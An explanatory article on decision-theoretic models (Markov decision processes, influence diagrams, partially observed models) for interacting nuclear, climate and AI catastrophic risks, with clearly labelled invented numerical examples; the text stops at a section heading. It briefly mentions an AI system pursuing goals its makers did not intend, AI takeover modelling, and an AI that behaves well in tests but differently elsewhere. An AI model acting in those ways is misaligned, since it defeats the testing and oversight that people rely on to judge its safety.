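# Formal decision models for interacting nuclear, climate and AI risks

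## Three risks that affect one another, and the parts of a decision model

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human civilisation worldwide. Most lists of such risks include nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), along with pandemics, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Each of the first three can make the others more or less likely or damaging, and a government that spends money on one risk has less to spend on the rest. Researchers have nevertheless often studied each risk separately.

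Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, offers ways to write down such a problem. A decision model lists the conditions the world could be in, the actions open to a decision maker, the chance of each result and how good or bad that result would be. These determine which course of action has the highest expected value. The simplest models have a planner, a single decision maker who acts for the whole world.

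### What counts as a catastrophe

Since 2022 the U.S. Code, in its title *Domestic Security*, has defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition sets no numerical threshold, but researchers have proposed several. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, use the death of a tenth of the human population as a rough benchmark. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, list others, from the death of a quarter of humanity down to somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. They call such thresholds arbitrary because, in their view, what matters is how an event changes the long-run course of civilisation.

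An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The U.S. Code defines "existential risk" more narrowly, as the risk of extinction only, so a collapse that people survived but never recovered from would not count.

Baum and Barrett distinguish three futures after a global catastrophe: extinction, survival without recovery until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, and recovery. They use this distinction to challenge the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 99 per cent. Parfit's argument assumes that the surviving 1 per cent rebuild quickly. Baum and Barrett reply that if they do not, the two catastrophes could cause comparable losses.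 A decision model therefore needs to distinguish permanent collapse from temporary collapse, and the chance of recovery may affect its results as much as the death toll does.

### Why separate assessments can mislead

The law that supplied the American definitions also ordered a government assessment. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) did the supporting analysis at RAND, a research organisation, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which covers six hazards in separate chapters. They report estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to above 80 per cent. They put the probability of warming beyond 4°C at less than 1 per cent. They call the likelihood of the AI hazard deeply uncertain and note that little evidence or rigorous modelling exists. They describe some interactions in the earlier chapters, such as how AI could amplify other hazards,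 but save the general discussion for the final chapter, where they call it critical to examine how hazards combine and give examples. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* also has separate chapters for climate change and weapons of mass destruction, although another chapter, on AI in military decision-making, cuts across these categories.

Risk estimates made separately for each hazard are hard to combine. The U.S. law requires a cumulative estimate over thirty years. Multiplying together the probabilities that each catastrophe does not happen, then subtracting the product from one, would work if the risks were independent, but they affect one another. A nuclear specialist's estimate of the risk of war already rests on assumptions, often unstated, about future warming, hunger and automation, and a climate specialist's estimate rests on assumptions about war.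 Unless these assumptions agree, the two estimates are based on inconsistent pictures of the future.

Even a correct estimate of the total risk would be of limited use to a government, which needs to know how its actions would change that total. *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* (Dudley, Pérez and colleagues, 2019) warns against what psychologists call narrow framing, the habit of considering one problem at a time. Specialists who each press for action on their own crisis may together use up resources that society will need for whichever disaster comes.

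### Four ways the risks interact

One event can change the probability of another. Willis and colleagues give the example that nuclear war could become more likely if armed forces rely too heavily on AI, or if an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. AI might also lower a risk by improving monitoring and analysis. A model represents these effects with two probabilities of war, one with the AI system in place and one without it.

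Two catastrophes together can do more or less damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that climate change could hamper recovery from another catastrophe, so a nuclear war in a hotter world might do more damage than the war and the warming would separately. The joint damage can also be smaller than the sum, because rising seas cannot destroy a port that a war has already destroyed. A link is an effect of one risk on the probability or the damage of another.

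A single action or budget can affect several risks even when the events do not affect one another. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses nuclear power as an example. Reactors can reduce warming by displacing fossil fuels, but a civilian nuclear programme can also help a state develop nuclear weapons. An analyst who looks only at the climate will miss the effect on weapons.

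Finally, a terminal event prevents any later catastrophe. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone in 2050, there is no nuclear war in 2060. Two independent dangers that would each have a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity in a century therefore give a total risk of 19 per cent, not 20, and two dangers of 50 per cent give 75 per cent. The value of reducing one terminal risk also depends on the size of the other, because people saved from the first danger still face the second.

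### The parts of a sequential decision

The vocabulary of these models is easier to learn from an ordinary example, such as a seaside town whose council decides once a decade how high to keep the sea wall.

The *state* describes the world at one time and includes everything needed to predict the model's next step. For the town, it might consist of the height of the wall, whether the sea is rising slowly or fast, and whether anyone still lives there. The *actions* are to leave the wall alone or to raise it. A *transition probability* is the chance of moving from one state to another in one time step, given the action taken. One example is the chance that an inhabited town with a low wall will be a ruin ten years later if the council does nothing.

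The *hazard* is the probability of a catastrophe in one time step, given that none has happened yet. Small hazards accumulate over time. If the hazard is 2 per cent a decade, the town has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times) and about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. An *absorbing state* is one that a system cannot leave. The town enters such a state if its residents abandon the ruins for good, and humanity would enter one if it went extinct.

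A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state, such as "raise the wall if it is low and the sea is rising fast; otherwise leave it". A council that adopts this rule does not know today whether it will be raising the wall in 2050. To compare policies, it needs a *utility*, a number for how good each outcome is, and a *discount factor*, the weight given to value one time step later relative to value now. With a factor of 0.9 per decade, a benefit a century away counts for about 35 per cent of the same benefit today. A constant hazard has a similar effect. A council that does not discount at all (a factor of 1) but faces the 2 per cent hazard should still multiply a benefit a century away by 0.82, the chance that the town will still exist then.

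A model has the *Markov property* if the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A model of repeated choice with this property is a *Markov decision process*. The standard way to find its best policy is to use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of what can follow from it.

The Markov property looks false as a claim about world history. Arnscheidt and colleagues treat path dependence, the influence of the route taken on what happens next, as fundamental to complex systems such as the world economy. In one of their examples, governments cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the stratosphere. If the spraying suddenly stopped, the planet would warm very quickly. A world that sprays can therefore have the same temperature today as one that cut its emissions, but very different prospects. A state that records only the temperature violates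 the Markov property, but also recording whether spraying is under way may restore it. For the property to hold, the state must include whatever part of the past still matters, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states.

### Why a one-off comparison is not enough

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis totals the expected gains and losses of each option and picks the best. Dudley and colleagues argue that this works for small, separate choices but breaks down for large, irreversible ones, partly because prices stop being a good measure of value. Somebody who sells a pint of blood for $50, for example, would not sell two gallons for $800, even though the price per pint is the same. Timing is also a problem, which can be illustrated with a few invented figures for the sea wall.

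Suppose a council can build a high sea wall for 10 million or a low one for 4 million. There is a 30 per cent chance that the sea will rise fast, in which case the low wall will let in a flood that costs 30 million. A one-off comparison gives an expected cost of 10 million for the high wall and 4 + 0.3 × 30 = 13 million for the low one, so the council builds high. But it could build low, watch the sea for a decade and add to the wall for 8 million if the rise proves fast. That policy costs 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.4 million on average, less than either wall in the one-off comparison, which missed the policy because it covered only those two options. An analyst could add it, along with every other plan of the form "do this, then that if such-and-such happens", but the analysis would then be a sequential model.

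The flexible plan benefits from keeping an option that building the high wall would close off. Dudley and colleagues recount that in 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the expected benefit of an irreversible decision falls once the analyst subtracts the value of the options it closes off. They also describe a 2012 study in which Linquiti and Vonortas modelled decisions about storm-surge barriers. Linquiti and Vonortas found that raising a barrier as information arrives can do better than fixing its height at the start, provided that there is time to learn before the damage begins and that institutions can act when they need to.

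Dudley and colleagues conclude from this that flexibility is generally preferable. That conclusion is less secure for catastrophes, because the damage, like the spending, can be irreversible. If the town faces some chance of a 30 million flood during the decade it waits behind the low wall, waiting is still the better choice as long as that chance is below 12 per cent. If the early flood would destroy the town for good, at a loss of 300 million, waiting is better only if the chance is below about 1.2 per cent. Since irreversible spending is a reason to delay and irreversible loss is a reason to act early, only a model that includes both, along with the chance of disaster while waiting, can be used to determine which reason is stronger in a given case.

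### Baum and Barrett's integrated assessment

The proposal to put all of these risks into one analysis comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011. They presented it at a colloquium in Los Angeles in 2017. Their starting point is ethical. An action *a* has the expected value

EV(a) = Σ P(c) ∫∫ U(c,s,t) · D(c,s,t) ds dt,

where the sum runs over the possible consequences *c*, P is the probability of each, U is utility at place *s* and time *t*, and D is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Baum and Barrett set D to 1 everywhere. The distant future then counts in full, and an event that could cut it short becomes very important even at a low probability.

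They want the assessment to answer four questions: what the risks are, how big they are, which actions can reduce them, and by how much. Because the stakes may be astronomically large or even infinite, they avoid calculating them and rank actions by cost-effectiveness:

ECE(a) = [P(catastrophe without a) − P(catastrophe with a)] × X / C(a).

C is the cost of the action and X is the severity of a global catastrophe. X is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison. Baum and Barrett acknowledge that this simplification treats all global catastrophes as equally bad. Choosing actions under a fixed budget then resembles the knapsack problem in operations research, in which a traveller picks the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag.

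In the textbook knapsack problem, each item's value is independent of what else is in the bag. Interacting risks violate that condition, and Baum and Barrett recast their questions in terms of "systems of risk" and suites of actions. Some actions help against many dangers at once, such as stockpiling food and building spare capacity into supply chains. These would be useful after almost any catastrophe that leaves survivors, so the case for them does not depend much on which catastrophe is most likely. Actions that may reduce some risks but increase others are harder to evaluate. Their main example is the decision whether to launch an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. It might cause a catastrophe or prevent several others, so the right choice depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. This decision depends heavily on numerical risk estimates,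 which are least reliable here.

These numbers may be impossible to obtain. Willis and colleagues conclude that deep uncertainty prevents a reliable assessment of the catastrophic potential of nuclear war, climate change and AI, and a sequential model needs more probabilities than a simple assessment does. Baum and Barrett say much of the value of their own model of how an AI takeover could happen lies in setting out the assumptions and seeing how each affects the risk. That is still a good reason to build a model, but it is a much weaker reason to trust the policy derived from it.

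Baum and Barrett describe a concept and some first steps but do not solve a joint model. Their cost-effectiveness formula compares the world with and without an action and has no time steps, so it cannot by itself represent waiting or learning. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) extends the approach to valuing research that reduces uncertainty, using asteroid-type impacts as an example. A search found no published model that covers nuclear war, climate change and AI together, fits its probabilities to evidence and solves for the best policy. The parts of such a model exist separately in theoretical work on several catastrophes at once, computed models of climate policy, surveys of expert opinion and game-theoretic models of states.

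## A Markov decision process for the three risks, worked through

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) from s to s' under a, a reward r(s) for each time step spent in state s, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of such models, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) also subtract a cost for each action. This term can be dropped if all actions cost the same.

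The value of a policy π from a starting state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, each discounted by how far away it is:

V^π(s) = E[r(s₀) + β r(s₁) + β² r(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

With β below 1, this sum stays finite even if the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − β). Boutilier and colleagues note that β can also stand for the chance that the process survives each step, the same equivalence between discounting and hazard as in the sea wall example.

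Another assumption is that the value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards. A target with a deadline, such as cutting emissions to zero by 2050, therefore fits only if the state records the date.

### The Bellman equation

Finding the best policy by listing and comparing them all quickly becomes impractical. A planner choosing among three actions in each of four states, in each of ten decades, has 3⁴⁰ possible policies, or about twelve billion billion.

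The mathematician Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argued that such a list demands far more information than anyone needs. It is enough to know what to do now, given the current state. He based the method on what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision is, the decisions after it must be the best ones for the state it leads to. The planner can therefore compare today's actions on the assumption that all later choices will be good ones. In symbols, the value of a state under the best policy is

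V(s) = max over a of [r(s) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')],

where the sum runs over all the possible next states. The value of being in a state is this step's reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the world may go next, under the action that makes the total largest.

One of Bellman's examples has the structure of a catastrophe problem. A miner owns two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each time the miner uses the machine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the chosen mine or breaks beyond repair, with different odds in each mine. A broken machine is an absorbing state with no further reward. The best policy is simply to work the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. But Bellman adds that Karlin and Shapiro had found a counterexample among more complicated problems, so a planner facing several dangers cannot assume that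 a rule of this kind will be right.

Howard (2002), who developed much of the early theory, recalls applying it to a catalogue business. The best policy balanced the immediate expected return against the effect on customers' future states, and the predicted gain was a few per cent of profit, or several million dollars a year. The company tried the policy on a monitored sample of customers before extending it to everyone, and the results closely matched the predictions. Nobody can test a policy for preventing extinction that way, so a model of global catastrophes depends much more heavily on its inputs.

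### Value iteration and backward solution

V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so the planner cannot find it just by evaluating the right-hand side. Value iteration starts with any guess, such as zero for every state, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) proves that exactly one set of values satisfies the equation and that the guesses converge to it. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most β.

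If the first guess is zero, the guess after n rounds is the best expected value with n steps left. The best action can depend on n. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot that can fetch the mail, which it always delivers, or coffee, which is worth three times as much but has only a 30 per cent chance of being delivered on each attempt. The robot should fetch the mail with two steps left but coffee with three, because three steps leave time for two delivery attempts. This effect fades as the number of steps grows. Bellman (1957) studied that long-run behaviour in *A Markovian decision process*, in connection with the problem of when to replace equipment. A discounted problem with no end date always has a best policy that depends only on the state.

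A quicker method is available if the world moves in one direction only. *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (Dai, Mausam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a doctoral student who must pass a qualifying exam, then a proposal, then a thesis defence. The value of the last stage does not depend on the earlier ones, so it makes sense to solve that stage first and work backwards. The algorithm groups states that can lead to one another and solves the groups in reverse order. On artificial problems with 100,000 states arranged in a hundred layers, it was six times as fast as ordinary value iteration.

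The advantage disappears when most moves are reversible, because nearly all the states then fall into one large group. Extinction is irreversible, but a model that allows recovery from a collapse loses some of this ordering.

### An invented world with four live states

The numbers in the following example are invented. They show how the calculation works and are not estimates of anything.

Each step is a decade. The climate is either stable or damaged, and AI is either limited or advanced, which makes four states. A fifth state, catastrophe, is absorbing. A decade is worth 1 if the climate is stable, 0.85 if it is damaged and 0 after a catastrophe. The discount factor is 0.75 per decade, equivalent to a discount rate of about 2.9 per cent a year, so a benefit a century away counts for less than 6 per cent of the same benefit today. The highest possible value, for a world that never suffers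 damage or catastrophe, is 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

The nuclear hazard starts at 4 per cent a decade. A damaged climate multiplies it by 1.5 and advanced AI multiplies it by 2. These two multipliers are the links. Advanced AI also brings a hazard of its own, 6 per cent a decade. If the planner does nothing, the four states look like this:

| Climate | AI | Reward | Nuclear hazard | AI hazard | Total hazard |
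|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Limited | 1 | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Stable | Advanced | 1 | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| Damaged | Limited | 0.85 | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Damaged | Advanced | 0.85 | 12% | 6% | 18% |

In each decade that the world survives, limited AI becomes advanced with probability 0.5 and a stable climate becomes damaged with probability 0.3. The two changes are independent and irreversible. The planner can take one action each decade: halve the nuclear hazard, halve the AI hazard, or cut the probability of climate damage from 0.3 to 0.1. Each action affects only that decade's probabilities.

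The choice of action fixes the chances of what comes next. From a stable climate with limited AI, the climate action and the nuclear action lead to these probabilities:

| Next state | After the climate action | After the nuclear action |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, limited | 43.2% | 34.3% |
| Stable, advanced | 43.2% | 34.3% |
| Damaged, limited | 4.8% | 14.7% |
| Damaged, advanced | 4.8% | 14.7% |
| Catastrophe | 4% | 2% |

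The arithmetic contains two simplifications. First, adding the hazards slightly overstates the danger. If the 12 per cent and the 6 per cent in the worst state were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17.3 per cent, not 18. Second, the hazards depend on conditions at the start of the decade, so if AI becomes advanced in the second year, the model still applies the lower hazard for the other eight. Boutilier and colleagues have the same problem with their robot, which may go to collect the mail in the same time step as the mail arrives, so the result depends on which happens first. Shorter steps would reduce the problem but require a new set of probabilities.

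### Solving the linked world

Since neither change can be undone, the planner can start with the state from which the only exit is catastrophe.

**Damaged climate, advanced AI.** Halving the nuclear hazard brings the total from 18 to 12 per cent, so the world survives the decade with probability 0.88. If it survives, it is in the same state again. The Bellman equation becomes V = 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.88 × V, which gives V = 2.500. The AI action leaves a hazard of 15 per cent and is worth 2.345. The climate action achieves nothing, because the damage has already happened, and is worth 2.208. (Value iteration gets to 2.500 more slowly. Starting from zero, its guesses for this state run 0.850, 1.411, 1.781, 2.026 and so on, and come within 0.001 of the answer after nineteen rounds.)

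**Damaged climate, limited AI.** There is no AI hazard and the climate is already damaged, so only the nuclear action has any effect. It reduces the hazard from 6 to 3 per cent. Half of the surviving worlds move to the state just solved and half stay in this one, so V = 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.97 × (0.5 × 2.500 + 0.5 × V), which gives V = 2.765.

When the climate is stable and AI is advanced, all three actions have an effect. The nuclear action has a value of 2.855, the AI action 2.817 and the climate action 2.768. The chance of catastrophe in the current decade is 14 per cent, and the planner does better to reduce that first. The nuclear action lowers it by four percentage points and the AI action by three, while the climate action does not lower it immediately.

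**Stable climate, limited AI.** The world begins in this state. The climate action is worth 3.128, the nuclear action 3.117 and the AI action, which has no effect yet, 3.059.

Each figure is the value of taking the named action every decade while the world stays in that state, and then taking the best action in any state it reaches later. The best policy is therefore to protect the climate while it is stable and AI is limited, and to work on the nuclear hazard in every other state. The planner starts with climate protection even though it is the only useful action that does not reduce the chance of catastrophe in the current decade. But its advantage over the next best action is less than half a per cent of the total value.

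### Solving it again without the links

Suppose that the planner believes the risks do not affect one another and sets both multipliers to 1. The nuclear hazard is then 4 per cent in every live state. Everything else stays the same, including the 6 per cent AI hazard. The solution changes in three of the four states:

| State | Best action with links | Value | Best action without links | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
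| Stable, limited | Climate | 3.128 | Nuclear | 3.280 |
| Damaged, limited | Nuclear | 2.765 | Nuclear | 2.977 |
| Stable, advanced | Nuclear | 2.855 | AI | 3.103 |
| Damaged, advanced | Nuclear | 2.500 | AI | 2.810 |

The values are higher without the links because that world really is safer. They do not mean that ignoring the links is an improvement.

Once AI becomes advanced, the links between the risks change which action is best. Without links, halving the AI hazard removes three percentage points and halving the nuclear hazard removes two, so the AI action is better. With links, the AI hazard is still 6 per cent a decade, but advanced AI doubles the nuclear hazard, to 8 per cent in a stable climate and 12 per cent in a damaged one. Halving the nuclear hazard then removes four or six points, so the best action in this invented world is to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

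The change at the start is subtler, because the nuclear action removes two points of hazard in both worlds, and the amount of damage the climate action prevents is also the same in both. The links change how much these effects are worth. With links, moving from a damaged to a stable climate is worth about 0.36, since a damaged climate lowers the reward and also raises the chance of war. Without links, it is worth about 0.30. Survival is worth more without links, because a survivor can expect a safer future. Compared with doing nothing for one decade and then following the best policy, the climate action adds about 0.052 in the linked world and the nuclear action adds 0.043. In the unlinked world, the climate action adds 0.043 and the nuclear action adds 0.047. This puts the nuclear action ahead at the start, by 3.280 to 3.275.

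If the planner follows the unlinked policy in a world where the links exist, its value is 3.047, about 2.6 per cent less than under the best policy. The percentage is small because most of the total value comes from decades that the world would have enjoyed anyway. A planner who never acted would get 2.895. The best policy adds 0.233 to that, and a planner who ignores the links loses about 35 per cent of the addition. Most of this loss comes from working on the wrong hazard after AI has become advanced, and very little from the wrong first action, since a planner who starts with the nuclear action but chooses correctly later gets 3.117.

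The mistake is easy to correct once the planner has the right probabilities. Howard's other method, policy iteration, starts from any policy, calculates its value in every state, and then switches to the best action in each state given those values. One round starting from the unlinked policy produces the best policy for the linked world. A planner with the wrong multipliers would see no sign of the error, because the algorithm solves the unlinked problem just as easily.

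### Safety work that the state forgets

In this example, it is pointless to work on AI safety before AI is advanced. The AI action halves a hazard that is still zero, and its effect is gone by the next decade. This result comes from how the example describes the world and is not a finding about priorities. The state includes the climate and the level of AI, but not what researchers learned earlier. A planner who worked on safety for thirty years therefore reaches advanced AI in the same state as one who did nothing, so both must have the same future in the model.

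As in the aerosol example, the remedy is to add the missing part of the past to the state, which is called state augmentation. Suppose that the state also records whether the planner has done the groundwork on AI safety, meaning a decade spent on the AI action while AI was limited, and that this groundwork permanently lowers the AI hazard from 6 to 3 per cent. There are now eight live states. Solving backward in the same way gives AI safety as the best first action, with a value of 3.182, against 3.130 for the climate action and 3.123 for the nuclear one. After the groundwork, the planner turns to the climate if it is still stable and AI is still limited, and otherwise to the nuclear hazard. If AI is limited and the planner has not yet done the groundwork, the AI action comes first even when the climate is already damaged.

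Adding one yes-or-no fact to the model changes the best first choice, and the margin is much wider than the earlier one between climate and nuclear work. This result assumes that a decade of early work permanently halves the hazard, an assumption that is made up, like the others in the model.

Recent models of AI development use a gradual version of the same idea. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). A year of research adds about 1.03 to the stock and so multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. That is a very large effect, and as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) acknowledges, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a rate of 0.086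 a month, which gives the same 1.03 over a year, and obtains it by fitting the model to a judgement about risk. Adding knowledge to the state lets a model represent early safety research, but the planner still has to estimate how much that research reduces the hazard.

The stock may also shrink. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a single funder who wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, to turn out well. Their model tracks money, research and influence over AI developers. Research can lose value when the technology changes direction, and so can influence if other developers take the lead. Unspent money earns interest, which gives the funder a reason to wait. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, when the actual rate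 was at most 3 per cent. They stress that the results rest on their own guesses for the inputs.

Cook and Corlouer represent other existential risks through the discount rate, set at 2 per cent a year in the standard case. This accounts for the chance that some other disaster makes the safety work useless. But the rate stays the same whatever the funder does and however far AI has advanced, so it cannot represent a link between AI and the other risks. A planner who wants to know whether AI safety spending also lowers the risk of nuclear war needs a model that includes the nuclear hazard as a separate quantity that AI can change.

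### How quickly the states multiply

Each new variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. The example has 2 × 2 = 4 live states, and including the record of early safety work makes 8. If the record had ten levels of knowledge instead of two, there would be 40. Adding three levels of tension between nuclear powers would bring that to 120, and a yes-or-no variable for whether countries hold emergency food stocks would make it 240. These additions are modest, and a model without some measure of tension would be of little use for studying nuclear war.

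If each state is described by yes-or-no facts, ten facts give 1,024 states, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion. The number of transition probabilities grows faster, because a full table needs an entry for every pair of states under every action. The original example, with five states and three actions, has 75 entries. Twenty yes-or-no facts would require about 1.1 trillion entries for each action. A computer may be able to store such a table, but no group of experts could fill it in one number at a time.

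Bellman complained in 1954 of the "excessive dimensionality" of listing whole sequences of decisions. His method avoids this because the planner compares only today's actions, but it still has to consider every state. Boutilier and colleagues report that the time needed to solve a fully observed MDP grows only as a polynomial in the number of states, so a small model is practical to solve. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts used to describe them, which makes a model with many facts hard to solve.

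Modellers often respond by making the description coarser. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another model of when donors should spend, lets them choose a rate only once a decade and ignores everything after two centuries. This leaves about twenty spending decisions instead of two hundred. The paper explains that yearly choices would have created too many variables for the optimisation software. But with ten-year steps, donors cannot react to anything that happens within a decade, which matters a great deal if AI changes substantially in two or three years.

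Another response is to leave out variables that seem unimportant. Boutilier and colleagues observe that operations research analysts often do this when building models by hand, dropping some features and combining others. With interacting risks, it is hard to know in advance which features are safe to drop. The record of early safety work seemed minor, but the choice of first action depended on it.

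Most entries in a trillion-entry table would be redundant, however. If food stocks don't affect whether AI becomes advanced, the table repeats the same probability of advanced AI for worlds with and without food stocks. Boutilier and colleagues show that a description of separate facts, and of which facts influence which, can be exponentially smaller than a list of states.

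## Decision networks, hidden facts and the value of finding out

An influence diagram, or decision network, represents a decision as a set of nodes connected by arrows. Chance nodes stand for uncertain facts, such as how fast the sea will rise. Decision nodes stand for choices, such as the height of a sea wall, and value nodes stand for what the decision maker cares about, such as the total cost.

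An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities there depend on the node the arrow comes from, and an arrow into a value node means that the payoff does. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker knows the fact before choosing. In the sea wall example, the council's flexible plan is to build a low wall and watch the sea for a decade, so an arrow runs from the sea's rise to the council's second decision. Without that arrow, the council's best choice would be to build the high wall at once, which costs 3.6 million more than the flexible plan does on average. That difference is the value of knowing the rate of rise before the second decision.

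A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each chance node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a complete set of facts is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The arrows must not form a loop. A graph with only chance nodes is a Bayesian network, which represents probabilities but not decisions. A dynamic decision network repeats an influence diagram for every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next. If the tables stay the same over time, two neighbouring steps are enough to define the whole network.

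### The three risks, arrow by arrow

In the invented world of the previous section, each decade has five chance nodes: the climate, the level of AI, whether the world has survived so far, whether a catastrophic nuclear war breaks out during the decade, and whether an AI catastrophe occurs during the decade. The planner's action is the decision node, and the worth of the decade is the value node.

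| From | To | What the arrow represents |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Next decade's climate | Damage is permanent |
| Action | Next decade's climate | The climate action cuts the chance of damage from 30% to 10% |
| AI | Next decade's AI | Limited AI becomes advanced half the time, and advanced AI stays advanced |
| Climate | Nuclear war | A damaged climate multiplies the hazard by 1.5 |
| AI | Nuclear war | Advanced AI multiplies the hazard by 2 |
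| Action | Nuclear war | The nuclear action halves the hazard |
| AI | AI catastrophe | Only advanced AI carries the 6% hazard |
| Action | AI catastrophe | The AI action halves the hazard |
| Survival, nuclear war, AI catastrophe | Next decade's survival | Either event ends the world for good |
| Climate, survival | Worth of the decade | 1, 0.85 or 0 |
| Climate, AI, survival | Action | The planner knows all three before choosing |

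The two arrows from the climate and AI to nuclear war represent the links between the risks. Solving the example without links means deleting those arrows.

The missing arrows are assumptions too. The network has no arrow from the action to the next level of AI, so the planner cannot slow AI down. It also has no arrow from nuclear war to the climate, because war ends everything in this example. A model in which people survive a nuclear war would need arrows from the war to the next decade's climate and AI.

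With separate nodes for the two catastrophes, the model no longer has to add their hazards together, as the earlier solution did. (The calculations below still add them, to keep the figures round.)

A variable is easier to add to a network than to a list of states. Adding the record of early AI safety work doubled the number of live states in the list, but it adds only one node to the network. That node has arrows coming in from its own past value, the level of AI and the action, and arrows going out to AI catastrophe and the planner's next decision. The tables for the climate and nuclear war do not change.

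### How many probabilities the network saves

Suppose the climate, AI and the tension between nuclear powers each have three levels, which makes 27 states. A full transition table for one action has 27 rows of 27 probabilities. Each row must add up to 1, so only 26 of its entries are free, and the table needs 27 × 26 = 702 numbers. If each variable depends only on its own previous level and that of one other variable, its table has nine rows with two free numbers each, which makes 18 numbers per variable and 54 in total. With ten such variables, the full table would need about 3.5 billion numbers per action, and the network of smaller tables would need 180.

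Part of this saving comes from assuming that each variable responds to only one of the others. If each responds to both of the others, the count rises from 54 to 162. The rest comes from assuming that, given the present state, the changes during a decade are independent. An international crisis that raises tension and interrupts AI research in the same decade would violate that assumption, and the modeller would have to add an arrow between the two variables within that decade. With every possible arrow in place, the three tables need 54, 162 and 486 numbers, which again total 702.

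The network is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for leaving arrows out. An arrow may be missing because researchers looked for an effect and found none, or because nobody has looked, and the calculation is the same in both cases. This is a problem for a model of interacting risks, because the model is built to represent the links between them, but each added link requires more numbers that are hard to estimate.

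The network also simplifies describing the problem much more than solving it. With thirty variables of three levels each, it would need only 540 numbers per action, but the planner might still have to act in any of about 200 trillion states.

### When the planner cannot see the state

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the true state. A real government might not know whether an ice sheet has begun to collapse irreversibly, or whether an AI system that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. When the planner can't observe such a fact, the arrow into the decision in the diagram comes from a signal, such as a satellite measurement or a test result, rather than from the fact itself. This makes the model a partially observed MDP.

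A planner in this position cannot follow a rule that names an action for every state, and instead needs a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in. After taking action a and seeing signal o, the planner updates the belief b using Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o|s′,a) × Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a).

The sum moves the old belief forward one time step. The first factor gives more weight to states in which the signal was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief includes everything in the past signals that helps predict the future, so it can replace the state in the Bellman equation. But even with two hidden states, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so the planner needs a policy for a continuous range instead of a short list of states. This generally makes partially observed problems much harder to solve.

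A hidden state can also be a constant that nobody knows. Suppose that the climate is stable and AI is advanced, but the planner does not know whether advanced AI doubles the nuclear hazard or leaves it unchanged, and considers the two equally likely. Leaving the climate action aside, these are the total hazards per decade:

| Choice | AI doubles the nuclear hazard | AI has no effect on it | Average |
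|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear action | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| AI action | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| Better action, multiplier known | 10% | 7% | 8.5% |

Without more information, the two actions are equally good. A planner who knew the multiplier would choose the nuclear action if it is 2 and the AI action if it is 1, for an average hazard of 8.5 per cent. Perfect information therefore lowers the hazard per decade by half a percentage point. If the climate stayed stable for a century, this information would raise the chance of surviving the century from 39.8 to 41.6 per cent.

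The planner cannot expect to learn the multiplier by waiting. Under the nuclear action, the world survives a decade with probability 0.90 if the multiplier is 2 and 0.92 if it is 1. The planner's probability that it is 2 therefore falls from 50 to only 49.5 per cent after one safe decade, and to about 44.5 per cent after ten. Even these small updates may be too large. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, point out that people can only observe a history in which no war has wiped them out, so a peaceful record is less reassuring than it looks. Useful evidence would have to come from events short of catastrophe, such as false alarms and how officers respond to them.

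### When a study is worth its cost

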